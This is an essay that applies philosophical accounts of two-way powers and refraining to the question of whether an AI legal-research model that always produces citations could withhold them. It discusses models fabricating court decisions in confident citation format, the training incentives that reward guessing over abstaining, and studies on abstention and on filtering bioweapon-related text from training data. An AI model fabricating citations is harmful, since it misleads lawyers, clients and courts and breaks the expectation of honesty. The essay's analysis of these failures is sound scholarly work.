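# Two-way powers and the ability to refrain in AI systems

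## Can a model that reliably does something also avoid it?

A two-way power is a power either to do something or to refrain from doing it, where it is up to the possessor which happens. Raising one's arm is the standard example. Salt's power to dissolve is one-way, because salt placed in water must dissolve. The idea of a two-way power goes back to Plato and Aristotle, and some contemporary philosophers, including Maria Alvarez and Helen Steward, hold that to act is to exercise such a power. The idea matters for AI models because the people who build and test them make claims about what a model can avoid doing. It is unclear what such a claim means when the model has done the thing in every observed case.

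Suppose a law firm uses an AI model for legal research. When a lawyer asks for a court decision that supports some point of law, the model always gives a citation, with the parties' names, the volume and page of the law report, the court, and the year. Often the decision is real. When the model's training has left it unable to reproduce a genuine one, it makes one up in the same format and the same assured tone. It has never replied that it has no decision to cite. Could it have withheld the citation?

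The model's developer needs an answer to choose a repair. If the model can withhold the citation but never does, a clearer instruction or different training rewards may be enough. If it can't, the developer has to build in that ability or put a separate check between the model and the lawyer.

Courts also have an interest in this question because they now receive many filings with invented citations. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated decisions under *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York federal case of June 2023 in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT. In August 2025 a federal judge in Arizona sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited 19 cases, 12 of them "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported" (Cronkite News, 2025). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a tracker with 2,203 court matters that involve AI hallucinations (false or invented output), 1,264 of them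 from 2026 alone. Judges have blamed whoever filed the document, imposing fees, fines and referrals to the bar, and the filer's duty to check does not depend on what the model could have done. The model's abilities would matter more if a customer sued the vendor. Some commercial research tools were labeled "hallucination-free" and still hallucinated, and a court weighing such a promise would want to know whether the product could decline a question at all.

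Philosophers ask this question to determine whether the model acts at all. According to the *Introduction* (2026) to a special issue on two-way powers from the Royal Institute of Philosophy, many writers treat these powers as what separates agents from the rest of nature. On this view, if the model had no such power over the citation, giving it was something that happened in the model, as dissolving happens to salt, and not an action.

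### How a model arrives at its answer

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. The program uses the weights and the user's text, called the prompt, to compute a probability for every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The pick is usually a random draw, called sampling, and a setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities beforehand. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs, even though the weights do not change.

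The developer first adjusts the weights over a long training stage until the model is good at predicting the next word in a huge body of existing text, then adjusts them again in later stages to make high-scoring answers more probable. Unless the developer has attached a search tool, nothing in this procedure involves looking up cases in a law library. Citations are easy to imitate because two surnames, a number, the abbreviation of a law report and another number will each be a likely continuation of the preceding text, whether or not the decision exists. Three of the cases cited in the Arizona brief did not exist, although they had case numbers and the initials of judges who sit on that court.

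The model in the example answers every time because its training rewards answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares such a model to a student in a hard exam. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right is then worth a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" is worth nothing, so a model optimised against such tests will learn to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human graders also often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, and scoring systems built on their judgements inherit that preference. But a student who fills in every blank to gain marks can still leave one empty, so these incentives don't tell us whether the model could do otherwise.

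The firm's model is not representative of all models. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested models on Thai law and counted how many of the statute sections they cited from memory did not exist. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692, while GLM 5.3 Flash, a cheaper model, invented 14.9 percent. The count covers only citations that a model gave, so a rate near zero does not show whether the model has memorized the statutes or holds back when its memory fails. For American case law, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent fall in hallucinated citations from one GPT model to the next.

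### Fabrication, abstention and refusal

Fabrication means presenting an invented answer as fact, and the standard example is a citation to a non-existent case. It differs from lying, at least on an old view found in Plato's *Hippias Minor*, where Socrates argues that only someone who has mastered a subject can lie about it, because telling the truth and telling falsehoods take the same expertise. When the firm's model fabricates a citation, it has no true one to give, but it might have given none.

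A model abstains when it declines because it does not know the answer, and refuses when it declines because it should not do what the request asks. If the lawyer had asked for help forging a judgment and the model had declined, that would be a refusal; "I know of no case on this point" is an abstention. Researchers do not always separate the two terms. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), for example, uses "refusal" for both and sorts the instances into those where the model cannot comply, for reasons such as missing information, and those where it should not. "Cannot" there means that the model cannot supply the answer. This section concerns the separate question of whether such a model can also hold back a false answer.

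Abstention, where a model declines because it lacks the knowledge to answer, and refusal, where it declines for safety, are related inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity that 213 matched sets of prompts produced in six small open models. A set might contain a request about a person who does not exist, a similar request for a real person's private details, and a harmless, answerable twin of each. The shift in activity from harmless twin to abstention pointed in much the same direction as the shift from harmless twin to refusal, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean identical. A detector trained on refusals also picked out abstentions with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but one trained on abstentions was only 58 to 63 percent accurate on refusals, not far above chance.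 A developer who shows that a model can refuse therefore learns something about how it declines, but has not shown that it abstains when it should.

### Ability, propensity and opportunity

An ability is what a person or system can do, whether or not they are doing it now. A propensity is how often a system does something under stated conditions. The firm's model has zero propensity to abstain, but this doesn't show that it lacks the ability.

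It is unsafe to infer that a model cannot avoid doing something because it reliably does it. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested whether 21 models could recall, without a search tool, the decisions on which American courts had relied. No model scored above 7 out of 100, and at least 89 percent of each model's failed answers named a specific authority. Some of those authorities will have been real cases that the court did not cite, so this is not a rate of fabrication. The prompt had told the models to act as legal research experts and list the relevant cases directly. Chen and colleagues then added an instruction for three open models not to guess if they were uncertain of a citation, and to state that they could not verify it. Llama-3.1-8B, whose failed answers had all named a specific authority before, now abstained in 37.3 percent of runs, Qwen3-14B in 30.1 percent and Mistral-7B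 in 1.7 percent. The answers became no more accurate. Llama's weights had not changed, so whatever enabled it to abstain was already there when its record suggested that it never would.

A recorded abstention shows that the model was able to abstain, but a long run of fabrications does not show that it was unable to.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) also separates ability from tendency when measuring models. One tendency it measures is "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. The test questions are deliberately easy, so that a wrong choice reflects the tendency and not a lack of skill. The paper also points out that more ability never hurts, while a propensity can do harm if it is too strong or too weak. For example, a legal assistant that abstained on every question would fabricate nothing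 but would be useless. *PropensityBench* (2025) similarly distinguishes what models can do from what they would do if given dangerous tools.

Ability also differs from opportunity. Alvarez (2013), in *Agency and Two-way Powers*, takes the distinction from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, for whom an ability is internal to the agent and an opportunity external. A cook who can make omelettes keeps that ability while asleep, and also in a kitchen without eggs, where she lacks the opportunity. Kenny thought the boundary hard to draw exactly. The skin doesn't mark it, since illness, like prison, may stop someone from using an ability she still has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player, who has the general ability to serve even when she is miles from any court, and has the specific ability as well when she stands at the service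 line with ball and racquet.

For a model, the weights are the natural candidate for what is internal, and the prompt and the permitted answer format for what is external. Demir's experiment shows how much the format matters. It uses an existing test in which a model reads a passage from a judgment and chooses which of five summaries fits the case that the passage cites. Software forces the model to answer with a single option. In the original version every option is a summary, so the model has no opportunity to abstain. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 items replaced the right summary with a wrong one. Six text-generating models still chose a wrong summary in 38 to 86 percent of those items. Even the worst of them, GPT-4o-mini, chose "none" about one time in seven. That is good evidence that it has a general ability to abstain, but weaker evidence that it could have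 chosen "none" on any particular item it got wrong, given that passage and that wording.

### What "the model can refrain" may mean

Salt in water has both the power and the opportunity to dissolve, so it must dissolve. Steward, in The Philosophers' Magazine, makes the same point about rust. Oxygen and water have the power to rust iron but cannot avoid using it, so in her terms inanimate things manifest their powers and do not exert them. A person with both the power and the opportunity to raise an arm can either raise it or leave it where it is. To refrain, in the sense that matters here, is to choose to leave it there instead of raising it, which is more than merely not raising it.

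The firm's model is like salt in that it does the same thing whenever the conditions hold, but other replies seem open to it, as they do to the person. Someone who claims that it can refrain from fabricating may mean any of three things.

The claim may be only that nothing prevents the other output. The model gives some probability to the words "I know of no such case", and no outside obstacle blocks them. A single abstention under the same conditions is enough to establish this, but it doesn't show that the model controls whether it abstains. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was, in a thin sense, able to roll a six, but she had no control over the result. Mistral's 1.7 percent may reflect only this thin kind of ability.

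A more demanding claim is that the model would withhold the citation if it tried. This follows the conditional analysis of ability in philosophy, on which a person is able to do something exactly when she would do it if she tried. It is close to what a developer wants to know, since a developer can hope to get the model to try. But it is hard to identify anything in a language model that counts as trying. The obvious substitute is an instruction not to guess. With that substitute, Llama's result is ambiguous. The model may have tried in every run and succeeded in about a third of them, or it may not have tried in the other runs, in which case those runs did not test its ability.

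Or the claim may be that the model has a two-way power proper, meaning that it is up to the model which output it gives. On Alvarez's account, being able to cook omelettes is a two-way power only if, when the cook has the eggs and the pan, it is up to her whether she makes one, and she determines that by her choice. A high rate of abstention or perfect obedience to the instruction would not show that a model has such a power. If the lawyer's wording and the developer's weights together fix which reply appears, or the odds of each, it is hard to see what remains for the model to determine. Someone might raise the same doubt about a person, given her brain and her circumstances. Alvarez explores how a two-way power could exist in a world where prior causes fix everything that happens, while Steward argues that it could not.

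## What makes a power two-way

Alvarez and Steward both trace the idea of a two-way power to Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, where the chief example is medicine. In the second chapter of Book Theta, Aristotle contrasts a doctor's skill with the heat of a fire. Fire can only heat things, while the doctor's skill enables her to produce either health or disease. *Introduction* explains that this is because the skill rests on an account of what health is, which also makes clear what the absence of health is. A doctor who knows how much of a drug will cure a patient also knows how much would poison him.

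In the fifth chapter Aristotle considers what makes such a power produce one effect and not the other. A fire heats wax whenever the wax is near it and nothing is between them. If medicine worked in the same way, a doctor's skill would produce all its possible effects whenever she was beside a patient and nothing prevented her from treating him, so she would make him healthy and ill at the same time. Since that is impossible, something besides the skill and the conditions must determine which effect she produces. Aristotle proposes that it is "desire or choice".

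Aristotle did not think that everything admirable in people is a two-way power. In the *Hippias Minor*, Socrates entertains the idea that justice is a skill, so that only a just person could do wrong at will. Aristotle holds instead that a just person's firm character makes unjust acts impossible for her, so her justice is not a two-way power. A developer who wants a model with a thoroughly dependable character wants something closer to justice, as Aristotle understands it, than to medicine.

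### Is Aristotle's argument about action?

Healing and harming are both actions, and a doctor who goes home without touching the patient does neither. It is not obvious that Aristotle's argument covers this case. Campbell (2026), in *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*, distinguishes two ideas that are both called two-way powers. A power for contraries is a power to do either of two opposed things, such as healing and harming. A power for contradictories is a power to do something or not do it, such as treating a patient or leaving him alone. Whether the law firm's model could have withheld its citation is a question about a power for contradictories.

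Alvarez finds a power for contradictories in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where, in the translation she uses, Aristotle says that whenever acting is in our power, not acting is too. Campbell objects that the Greek phrase behind "in our power" means "up to us" and has no connection with *dunamis*, Aristotle's word for a power. The context doesn't support Alvarez's reading either. Aristotle is arguing there that people's vices are as much their own doing as their virtues, and for this he needs to claim only that we, rather than nature, necessity or chance, cause our omissions as well as our actions. Elsewhere he says that a captain's absence can cause a shipwreck if the captain would have steered the ship to safety. None of this implies that acting and omitting to act come from a single power.

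Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, relies on the fifth chapter of Theta. In the translation she quotes, "the animal" does whichever of two things it desires decisively, and she takes this as a sign that Aristotle was interested in a difference between living and lifeless things as well as in the special case of human skill. Campbell replies that the Greek sentence has no expressed subject and that the translator supplied "the animal". The preceding lines contrast rational with non-rational powers, and Aristotle restricts choice to adult human beings. Campbell seems to me to have the better case on the text, though Steward claims only that there is some evidence for her reading.

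In a 2026 paper from the same special issue as Campbell's, Kim Frost also denies that the argument concerns voluntary action. According to Frost, an Aristotelian two-way power consists in systematic knowledge. A doctor must understand how health is connected with many other things, such as the body's uniform state and its temperature, and a person can act voluntarily without any knowledge of this kind. Frost concludes that Aristotle's view of two-way powers has little to do with freedom. Campbell goes further and argues that the doctor's knowledge by itself is a power to contemplate health or disease, not to heal or harm. To bring about either health or disease, she must also desire it, so her knowledge is only part of the cause.

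If Frost and Campbell are right, the claim that to act is to exercise a two-way power cannot rest on Aristotle's authority, though it has later precedents. In the Middle Ages, John Duns Scotus described the will as a power that can perform an act, perform the opposite act, or not act at all. In 1788, Thomas Reid called the quality that enables a cause to produce an effect "active power", and held that whoever has it can also leave it unused. Buckareff, in *Two-Way Powers as Derivative Powers*, finds today's accounts closer to Scotus and other medieval defenders of the will's independence than to Aristotle.

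### Alvarez: ability, opportunity and choice

*Agency and Two-way Powers* starts from the claim that someone has it in her power, at a given time, both to do something and not to do it only if she has the ability and the opportunity to do it, and the ability and the opportunity not to do it. Alvarez uses "ability" to mean know-how. The test for know-how is, very roughly, repeated success, so making one edible omelette would not show that someone can cook omelettes.

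It must also be up to the agent whether she uses the ability. Alvarez points out that this is true of cooking omelettes but not of hearing. If a bell rings beside a person with working ears, she hears it. She may be able to block her ears, but that changes the conditions, and once the conditions are right she has no say in whether she hears. If she hears nothing, either the conditions were wrong or she has lost her hearing, perhaps temporarily. A cook who leaves the eggs in their box need not have lost any ability, and nothing need be wrong with her kitchen, because she has chosen not to cook. Alvarez does not think this choice has to be a separate, earlier mental event. A decision not to greet someone may simply consist in not greeting them.

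Some things people do are not exercises of a two-way power. Suppose a man deliberately presses a button and unknowingly starts a war. Alvarez says that he had a two-way power to press the button but not to start the war, at least by that means, because he did not know that pressing the button was a way to start one. He still started the war, since he did so by pressing the button.

A more serious difficulty is that people seem to do many things they cannot help doing. When a doctor taps someone's knee and the leg kicks, or when a sleepwalker crosses the landing, Alvarez attributes the movement to systems within the person and not to the person. But she thinks that a prisoner who signs a confession under torture, or an addict who takes the drug, does act and keeps the ability and the opportunity to refrain, however hard refraining may be. Her main reason is that we can measure someone's capacity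 to resist only by seeing whether he resists. She adds that addicts sometimes give up from one day to the next, and that therapists treat compulsive behaviour by getting patients used to refraining from it, which could hardly begin if the patients were unable to refrain.

The point about therapy is good evidence that these patients have the general ability to resist, but weaker evidence that a particular patient could have resisted when he gave in. If we cannot measure the capacity to resist, we have no better grounds for saying that he could have resisted than that he could not.

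### Why not two one-way powers?

It is tempting to say that the cook simply has two ordinary powers, one to make omelettes and one to leave the eggs alone, and that both are one-way. Alvarez argues that this is impossible. Her argument takes up the one she finds in Aristotle's fifth chapter, with doing and not doing in place of health and disease:

1. A one-way power must show itself whenever the conditions for it are met.
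2. Suppose that the cook's power to make an omelette or not to make one consists of two one-way powers.
3. She is now in her kitchen with the ability and the opportunity to make one, and also with the ability and the opportunity not to. The conditions for both powers are therefore met.
4. So both must show themselves, and she both makes an omelette and does not make one.
5. That is a contradiction, so her power does not consist of two one-way powers.

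The argument is valid, but a lot depends on the third step. Someone who thinks that human powers work like salt's power to dissolve in water will say that the conditions for exercising them include preference as well as ability and opportunity. The conditions for making the omelette then include wanting to make it more than not, and those for leaving the eggs alone include the opposite preference. The cook never has both preferences at once, so the two powers never have to be exercised together and no contradiction follows.

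Alvarez would reject this way out because she thinks it confuses the conditions for using an ability with the conditions for having it. A cook with no wish to leave the eggs alone won't leave them, but it doesn't follow that she can't. That is a fair point about having an ability, but the opponent can accept it and still maintain that once the preference is in place, what the cook does is as necessary as the dissolving of the salt. Alvarez needs to show that it isn't, and the five steps alone do not.

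### Steward: settling what was open

In her 2012 book, *A Metaphysics for Freedom*, Steward argued that to act is to settle something that was still open. While I am sitting in a chair, it is open whether I will be standing a moment from now. If I get up, I settle that question one way, and if I stay seated, I let it be settled the other way. Steward thinks that animals do this throughout their waking lives, usually without deliberating or consciously deciding anything.

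*Agency as a Two-Way Power* defines a two-way power as one that an agent can either exercise or not exercise at a given moment, even if everything before that moment is the same. So no set of prior conditions is sufficient for an action in the way that some set is sufficient for salt to dissolve. This requirement is stronger than Alvarez's, which does not by itself rule out that prior causes determine everything.

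Steward's version of the argument against two one-way powers concerns powers to act at particular times. Everyone agrees that a person can have, at the same time, a general power to stand up and a general power to sit down. Steward claims that at noon, with conditions exactly as they are, the person also has two more specific powers, the power to stand at noon and the power to sit at noon. If each of these had to be exercised once its conditions were met, the person would have to stand and sit at the same time.

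Steward's opponents will deny that I had both specific powers. They think that for me to have stood at noon, something else would have had to be different, such as my reasons or the state of my brain. She recognises that many philosophers think this. Her argument shows which claim they have to reject, but gives them little reason to accept it.

Steward also disagrees with Alvarez about what happens when an agent does not act. For Alvarez, deliberately not greeting an acquaintance can itself be an exercise of the power to greet or not to greet. In *Responses*, Steward (2013) remarks that she has not sung for the past hour, but she does not want to say that she has spent the hour exercising the negative half of a power to sing or not to sing. On her view, she had the power throughout and did not use it, since not acting does not require an agent to do anything.

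### Frost's dilemma

This disagreement matters for an objection by Frost, which Steward quotes and answers in her 2020 paper. Frost starts from the common assumption that a power is defined, at least in part, by what it is a power to do. A single description might fit both exercises of the supposed two-way power to cry or to refrain from crying. For instance, if refraining is a special kind of acting, then the person acts whether she cries or holds back her tears. In that case, the power is a power to do one thing, and it is a one-way power that can be exercised in different ways. Being able to cry on any day of the week does not make crying a seven-way power either.

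If no single description fits both crying and refraining from crying, it is hard to see why we should speak of one power. The person would instead have two one-way powers, one to cry and one to refrain from crying. Whichever of these possibilities is true, Frost argues, there is no special class of two-way powers that could distinguish free agents from everything else.

If Alvarez's five steps succeed, they show that a pair of one-way powers would lead the agent into a contradiction. They don't explain what makes cooking and not cooking two exercises of the same power, so they don't resolve this dilemma.

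Frost himself thinks Aristotle offers a way out if we give up Canonicalism, Frost's name for the principle that every exercise of a power is a case of doing what the power is properly a power to do. Medicine is properly the power to heal, but a poisoner with medical training also exercises it, because he arrives at the poison by the same knowledge and reasoning that would have led him to the cure, with the steps reversed. Healing and harming need not fit one description, since one body of knowledge explains both. In his 2026 paper, Frost treats this as the chief merit of Aristotle's view, which he calls the best in the history of Western philosophy because every other view makes at least one of the contrary exercises merely accidental to the power.

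Steward doubts that Frost's solution is general enough. Medicine has a definite opposite because it has a definite goal, but the opposite is much less clear for knowledge of chemistry, French or mathematics. Someone can use French to do harm, but harm isn't opposed to French the way disease is opposed to health. She also wants an account that covers animals with no systematic knowledge. And Frost's solution explains how one power can have contrary exercises, but not how anyone can refrain, since poisoning a patient is not the same as leaving him alone.

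In her 2013 reply, Steward raises a further problem with letting desire determine how a two-way power is exercised. If we add the doctor's desire to the other conditions, together they may make it necessary that she heals, and then her power looks one-way after all. Someone who follows Aristotle must explain why desire is not one more condition. Steward imagines a doctor whose medical knowledge is intact but who cannot work during attacks of severe anxiety. The absence of anxiety seems to be a condition for using his skill, as the absence of paralysis would be, and it is hard to say why the presence of a desire should be different.

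She suggests that a desire, in the relevant sense, need not exist before the action. We see that someone has done something willingly and say, on that basis, that she wanted to do it. This seems right for small actions such as crossing one's legs, but less convincing for a smoker who has longed for a cigarette for an hour before lighting one.

### Counting the two ways

Steward answers the dilemma by accepting that there is one description. Agency is the power to act, and agents exercise it only when they act (which may include some cases of refraining, as when one person snubs another by not greeting him). The word "two" counts the ways things may go when someone has the power and an opportunity to use it, rather than kinds of exercise, so the singer may sing or not sing. Frost had complained that there is nothing metaphysically deep about the number two, and Steward replies that its importance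 here comes from negation. Singing is the singer's own action only because she need not have sung, even though she had the ability and the opportunity.

She also questions the dilemma's starting assumption. To identify powers by what they are powers to do, we need to know when two things are doing the same thing, and we cannot always tell from the verb. A doctor and a drug can both cure malaria, but the doctor's power to cure is plausibly a different power from the drug's, because the doctor can exercise it or not while the drug has no alternative. Likewise, lawyers and the firm's model both cite cases, but we cannot infer from the shared verb that they share a power.

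Vanessa Carr, who also writes about refraining in the 2026 special issue, thinks the difference between Steward and Alvarez is largely one of labels. If refraining counts as an exercise, then it is up to the cook how she exercises her power. If it does not count, then it is up to her whether she exercises it. Either way, it is up to her whether she makes the omelette. This seems right to me, but it limits Steward's answer to Frost. A change of label may remove the need for a single description of acting and refraining, but it doesn't explain how a two-way power differs from a mere possibility that things will go either way. Steward denies that a radioactive atom has a two-way power, even though it may be open whether the atom decays at a given moment. So two possible outcomes are not enough for a two-way power, and the distinction depends on what "up to the agent" means.

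Several philosophers take this phrase to mean that the agent causes one outcome or the other. According to *Introduction*, Carr thinks this can't be right if, as Steward holds, nothing beforehand determines what the agent does. On Carr's view, a person who raises her arm determines that the arm rises, but not by causing it. The rising is part of her action, or the same event as it, rather than a separate event that the action produces, so by raising her arm she determines that it rises.

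### Two-way powers made out of ordinary ones

The accounts so far treat a two-way power as basic, or at least as something we could not build out of one-way powers. Buckareff thinks we can. He grants that people who make decisions have to think of themselves as able to go either way, and he does not want to abandon the concept of a two-way power. He denies only that it corresponds to anything in the world beyond one-way powers.

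Buckareff has two objections to those who believe in the additional ingredient. The first is that they leave choices underexplained. They say that an agent must have reasons before she can use the power, and that she responds to those reasons, but that the reasons do not trigger the power. They therefore don't explain why she used it one way rather than the other. The second is that a basic power of this kind would be a non-physical feature of the agent, and anything with a non-physical feature is not wholly physical. He concludes that believers in basic two-way powers must also believe that minds are a different kind of thing from bodies. He admits that he argues this quickly, and someone who sees these powers as natural features of living animals has no obvious reason to call them non-physical. The objection about explanation is harder to answer, since Steward and Alvarez both deny that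 an agent's reasons make her action necessary.

Buckareff instead treats a two-way power as what the metaphysician George Molnar called a derivative power, which a complex thing has because of the powers of its parts and the relations between them. Baking soda can neutralise hydrochloric acid because of what its atoms can do and how they are bonded, with no extra neutralising power on top of these. Buckareff applies this to a dinner guest, Soren, whose host offers him cherry pie. Soren craves pie but also wants to avoid empty calories. He believes that he can eat the pie or decline it, but not both, and he intends to make up his mind. Each of these states has some power to move him, and Buckareff calls the strength of each power its valence. At first the pulls towards and away from the pie are equal. Then the pie's smell and appearance, and the thought that one slice is hardly gluttony, strengthen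 the pull towards it, and Soren forms the intention to eat. If the pie had been stale and he had been full, he would have decided to decline it. If the pulls had stayed equal, he would have made no decision.

This gives Buckareff a reply to Alvarez's five-step argument. He denies that opposed powers must both manifest whenever they are present together. An iron nail lying between two magnets has a power to move left and a power to move right, but it moves only towards the stronger magnet, and if the magnets are equally strong it stays where it is. A power can manifest only if no stronger power opposes it, so the third step of Alvarez's argument fails.

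A believer in basic two-way powers will answer that the nail doesn't control where it goes, and that on this theory Soren doesn't control what he decides either. Buckareff replies that the decision is up to Soren because the system of powers that settles it, including his wants and beliefs, is Soren himself. I think this explains why the decision is Soren's better than it explains why he could have decided otherwise. Buckareff also considers a case where the balance is so heavily against the pie that there is only a remote possibility that Soren will eat it. He says Soren still has the power to choose the pie, since some of his powers still point that way. He also notes that Steward doesn't think having a power to do something requires a real chance that one will do it.

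### What the accounts would require of the firm's model

Frost's Aristotelian account would require the model to have systematic knowledge of the law from which it could work out both how to support a point and how to give false support for it. The model would also need something that played the part of desire or choice in deciding between the two. But the contrary of a sound citation is a false one, as disease is the contrary of health, and "I know of no case on this point" is neither. So even if the model met both requirements, the developer would still not know whether it could withhold a citation.

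Alvarez's account applies more directly. When the lawyer asks the question, the model would have to be able to give a citation and able to withhold one, and the ability to withhold would have to be more than occasionally abstaining by luck. The prompt and the permitted format would have to allow both replies. The model's own choice would also have to determine which reply it gave, though the choice need not be a separate step before the answer.

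Her example of the button suggests that a model could have the power to give or withhold citations without having the power to refrain from fabricating them. If the model couldn't tell an invented decision from a real one, it might fabricate a decision in the way that someone starts the war by pressing the button. It would do so by citing, without having the relevant power over the fabrication. To refrain from fabricating, and not just from citing, the model would need some indication that it had no real decision to give.

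Steward would require more at the moment of answering. Even with the weights, the prompt and everything else up to that moment fixed, it would still have to be open whether the model gave the citation, and the model itself would have to settle this by giving it or not. Withholding the citation would not have to be an action. However, Steward now holds that only living things have two-way powers, so a model could satisfy her account only if she is wrong about that restriction.

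On Buckareff's account, the developer could look for the power among the model's parts. Something in the model would have to tend towards giving a citation and something else towards withholding it, and the two would have to be connected so that their combined strength determined which happened. Two opposed tendencies would not be enough, since the nail between the magnets has those too. Together with the rest of the system, they would have to play the role that Soren's wants, his beliefs about his options and his intention to make up his mind play in him. The tendency to withhold might still be the weaker one on every observed occasion, and a model that had never withheld a citation could, on this account, always have had the power to do so.

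## Refraining, being unable and being blocked

A lawyer at the firm asks the model to correct the grammar of a letter, and the model does so without citing any court decision. It would be odd to say that it refrained from citing one, since people refrain from only a few of the countless things they don't do. So even if a model has the power to withhold a citation, a missing citation may have nothing to do with that power. The model may not know of a relevant decision, or a separate program may have deleted the reference before the lawyer saw it.

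### Three definitions of refraining

Alvarez observes in *Agency and Two-way Powers* that every kind of action has a matching kind of not-doing, which is just the absence of any action of that kind. Someone asleep, for example, is not voting, speaking or flying to the moon. Philosophers who define refraining add a further condition to this absence, but they disagree about what it should be.

A trainee at the law firm writes a memo about a client's lease. She knows of a decision that would help the client but does not mention it. Has she refrained from citing it?

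In *Norm and Action* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright says that an agent forbears from doing something on a given occasion if she can do it but does not. By this definition, someone who could have cited a decision but did not has forborne from citing it, whether she thought it too weak to rely on or never thought of it. Von Wright treated this as the weakest in a series of senses of "forbear". In the stronger senses, the agent must also know that she can do the thing, or decide to leave it undone, or even feel tempted to do it.

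Carr's definition is close to the sense in which the agent decides. She takes refraining to be, roughly, choosing not to do something when doing it is a salient option for the agent. The trainee refrained if she had the decision in mind and left it out, but not if she never thought of it. This requires little reflection, since for Carr, as for Alvarez, the omission can itself be the choice. Carr allows that a dog can refrain from eating a treat until its trainer gives a signal.

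Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff approached the matter through logic. In the late 1980s they proposed that we analyse statements about action with the phrase "the agent sees to it that A", where A is any statement, such as "the memo cites the decision". Logicians shorten the phrase to [a stit: A]. Several futures are possible at any moment, and an agent's choice rules some of them out. In one common version of the logic, an agent sees to it that A when two conditions hold:

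1. A is true in every future that her choice leaves open.
2. A was not already inevitable, because A is false in at least one of the futures that were possible before she chose.

To refrain from A is then to see to it that one does not see to it that A:

[a stit: not [a stit: A]]

The two conditions now apply to the inner part, "not [a stit: A]". The trainee's choice must guarantee that she does not see to it that the memo cites the decision. This must not have been inevitable, so she must have had another choice at that moment by which she would have seen to it that the memo cited the decision. The formula doesn't include her thoughts, so she counts as refraining even if the decision never crossed her mind, provided that she could have cited it at that moment.

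This is very close to von Wright's definition with a strict reading of "can". Alvarez reports that von Wright distinguished the "can do" of success, which always concerns a particular occasion, from the "can do" of know-how, which does not. If the trainee can't recall the name of the case as she types, she still knows how to cite cases, but citing this one isn't open to her at that moment. She does not refrain from citing it on Belnap and Perloff's formula, but whether she does on von Wright's definition depends on which sense of "can" we use.

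On all three definitions, no one can refrain from doing what she cannot do. A trainee who leaves out the decision because she has never heard of it does not refrain from citing it. This is awkward for developers, because claiming that a model refrains from explaining how to make a nerve agent implies that it could explain this.

Carr's definition is the most useful one for claims about safety. Under von Wright's, a model that can fabricate refrains from doing so whenever it corrects a letter or adds up a column of figures. A developer could therefore report thousands of cases of restraint without ever putting the model in a situation where it might fabricate.

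### Why an output may be absent

Suppose the firm's model takes the trainee's place. The decision about leases is real, but the lawyer receives no citation of it. The table gives five possible explanations and shows whether, under each definition, the model has refrained from citing the decision.

| Why no citation appears | Von Wright | Carr | Belnap and Perloff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge: the model's training left it unable to reproduce the citation | No | No | No |
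| The matter never arose: the lawyer only wanted help with the grammar of a letter | Yes, if the model can cite it | No | Yes, if citing it was open to the model at that moment |
| Chance: the model gave the citation a fair probability, but the random draw fell on other words | Yes, if the model can cite it | No | No, because the draw settled the matter |
| Outside block: a separate program deleted the citation after the model wrote it | No, because the model did cite it | No | No |
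| Selection: the model had the citation available as a reply and selected another reply over it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answers in the last row assume that a model can select a reply, which the accounts of two-way powers dispute. The row on chance assumes that a random draw is not a choice by the model, just as the decay of a radioactive atom is not a choice by the atom.

An omission can matter even when it is not a case of refraining. In Alvarez's example, a hamster dies because its owner forgot to feed it. The owner caused the death by not feeding it, though Alvarez finds it unclear whether forgetting is an exercise of agency. Similarly, an AI legal assistant that never mentions the one court decision that would have won the case harms the client, whichever row of the table explains the omission.

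The lawyer sees an answer without the citation in every row. To tell the explanations apart, a tester has to change the conditions. She can paste the decision into the prompt to supply the missing knowledge, or ask for it by name so that the matter arises. She can also repeat the request many times to see how much depends on chance, and read the model's text before the separate program processes it. If the citation still doesn't appear, selection becomes a more plausible explanation, but she hasn't proved it, because there may be some other obstacle she hasn't thought of.

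### Making a model unable

Developers sometimes want a model to lack certain knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model ignorant of biology relevant to biological weapons by removing the subject from its training text. They compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms typical of such research. In the stricter of their two main methods, they discarded every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. They then trained two otherwise identical models with 6.9 billion weights, one on the remaining text and one on unfiltered text, using 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) for each.

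To measure what the models knew, the researchers used published multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge. A model can get some of these questions right without that knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent, and three other language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405. On the other 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.0 percent and the filtered one 35.4 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent. They also ran a harder version that left the options out of the prompt and checked which of the four answers the model gave the highest probability. The unfiltered model scored 36.3 percent on this version and the filtered one 24.4 percent, no better than guessing. On a broad test of general knowledge, the filtered model scored less than two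 points below the unfiltered one.

A low score could mean that the filter had removed practice with this kind of test as well as the biology. To check, the researchers gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other fields. Both improved by about two points on the biology test, so the gap remained.

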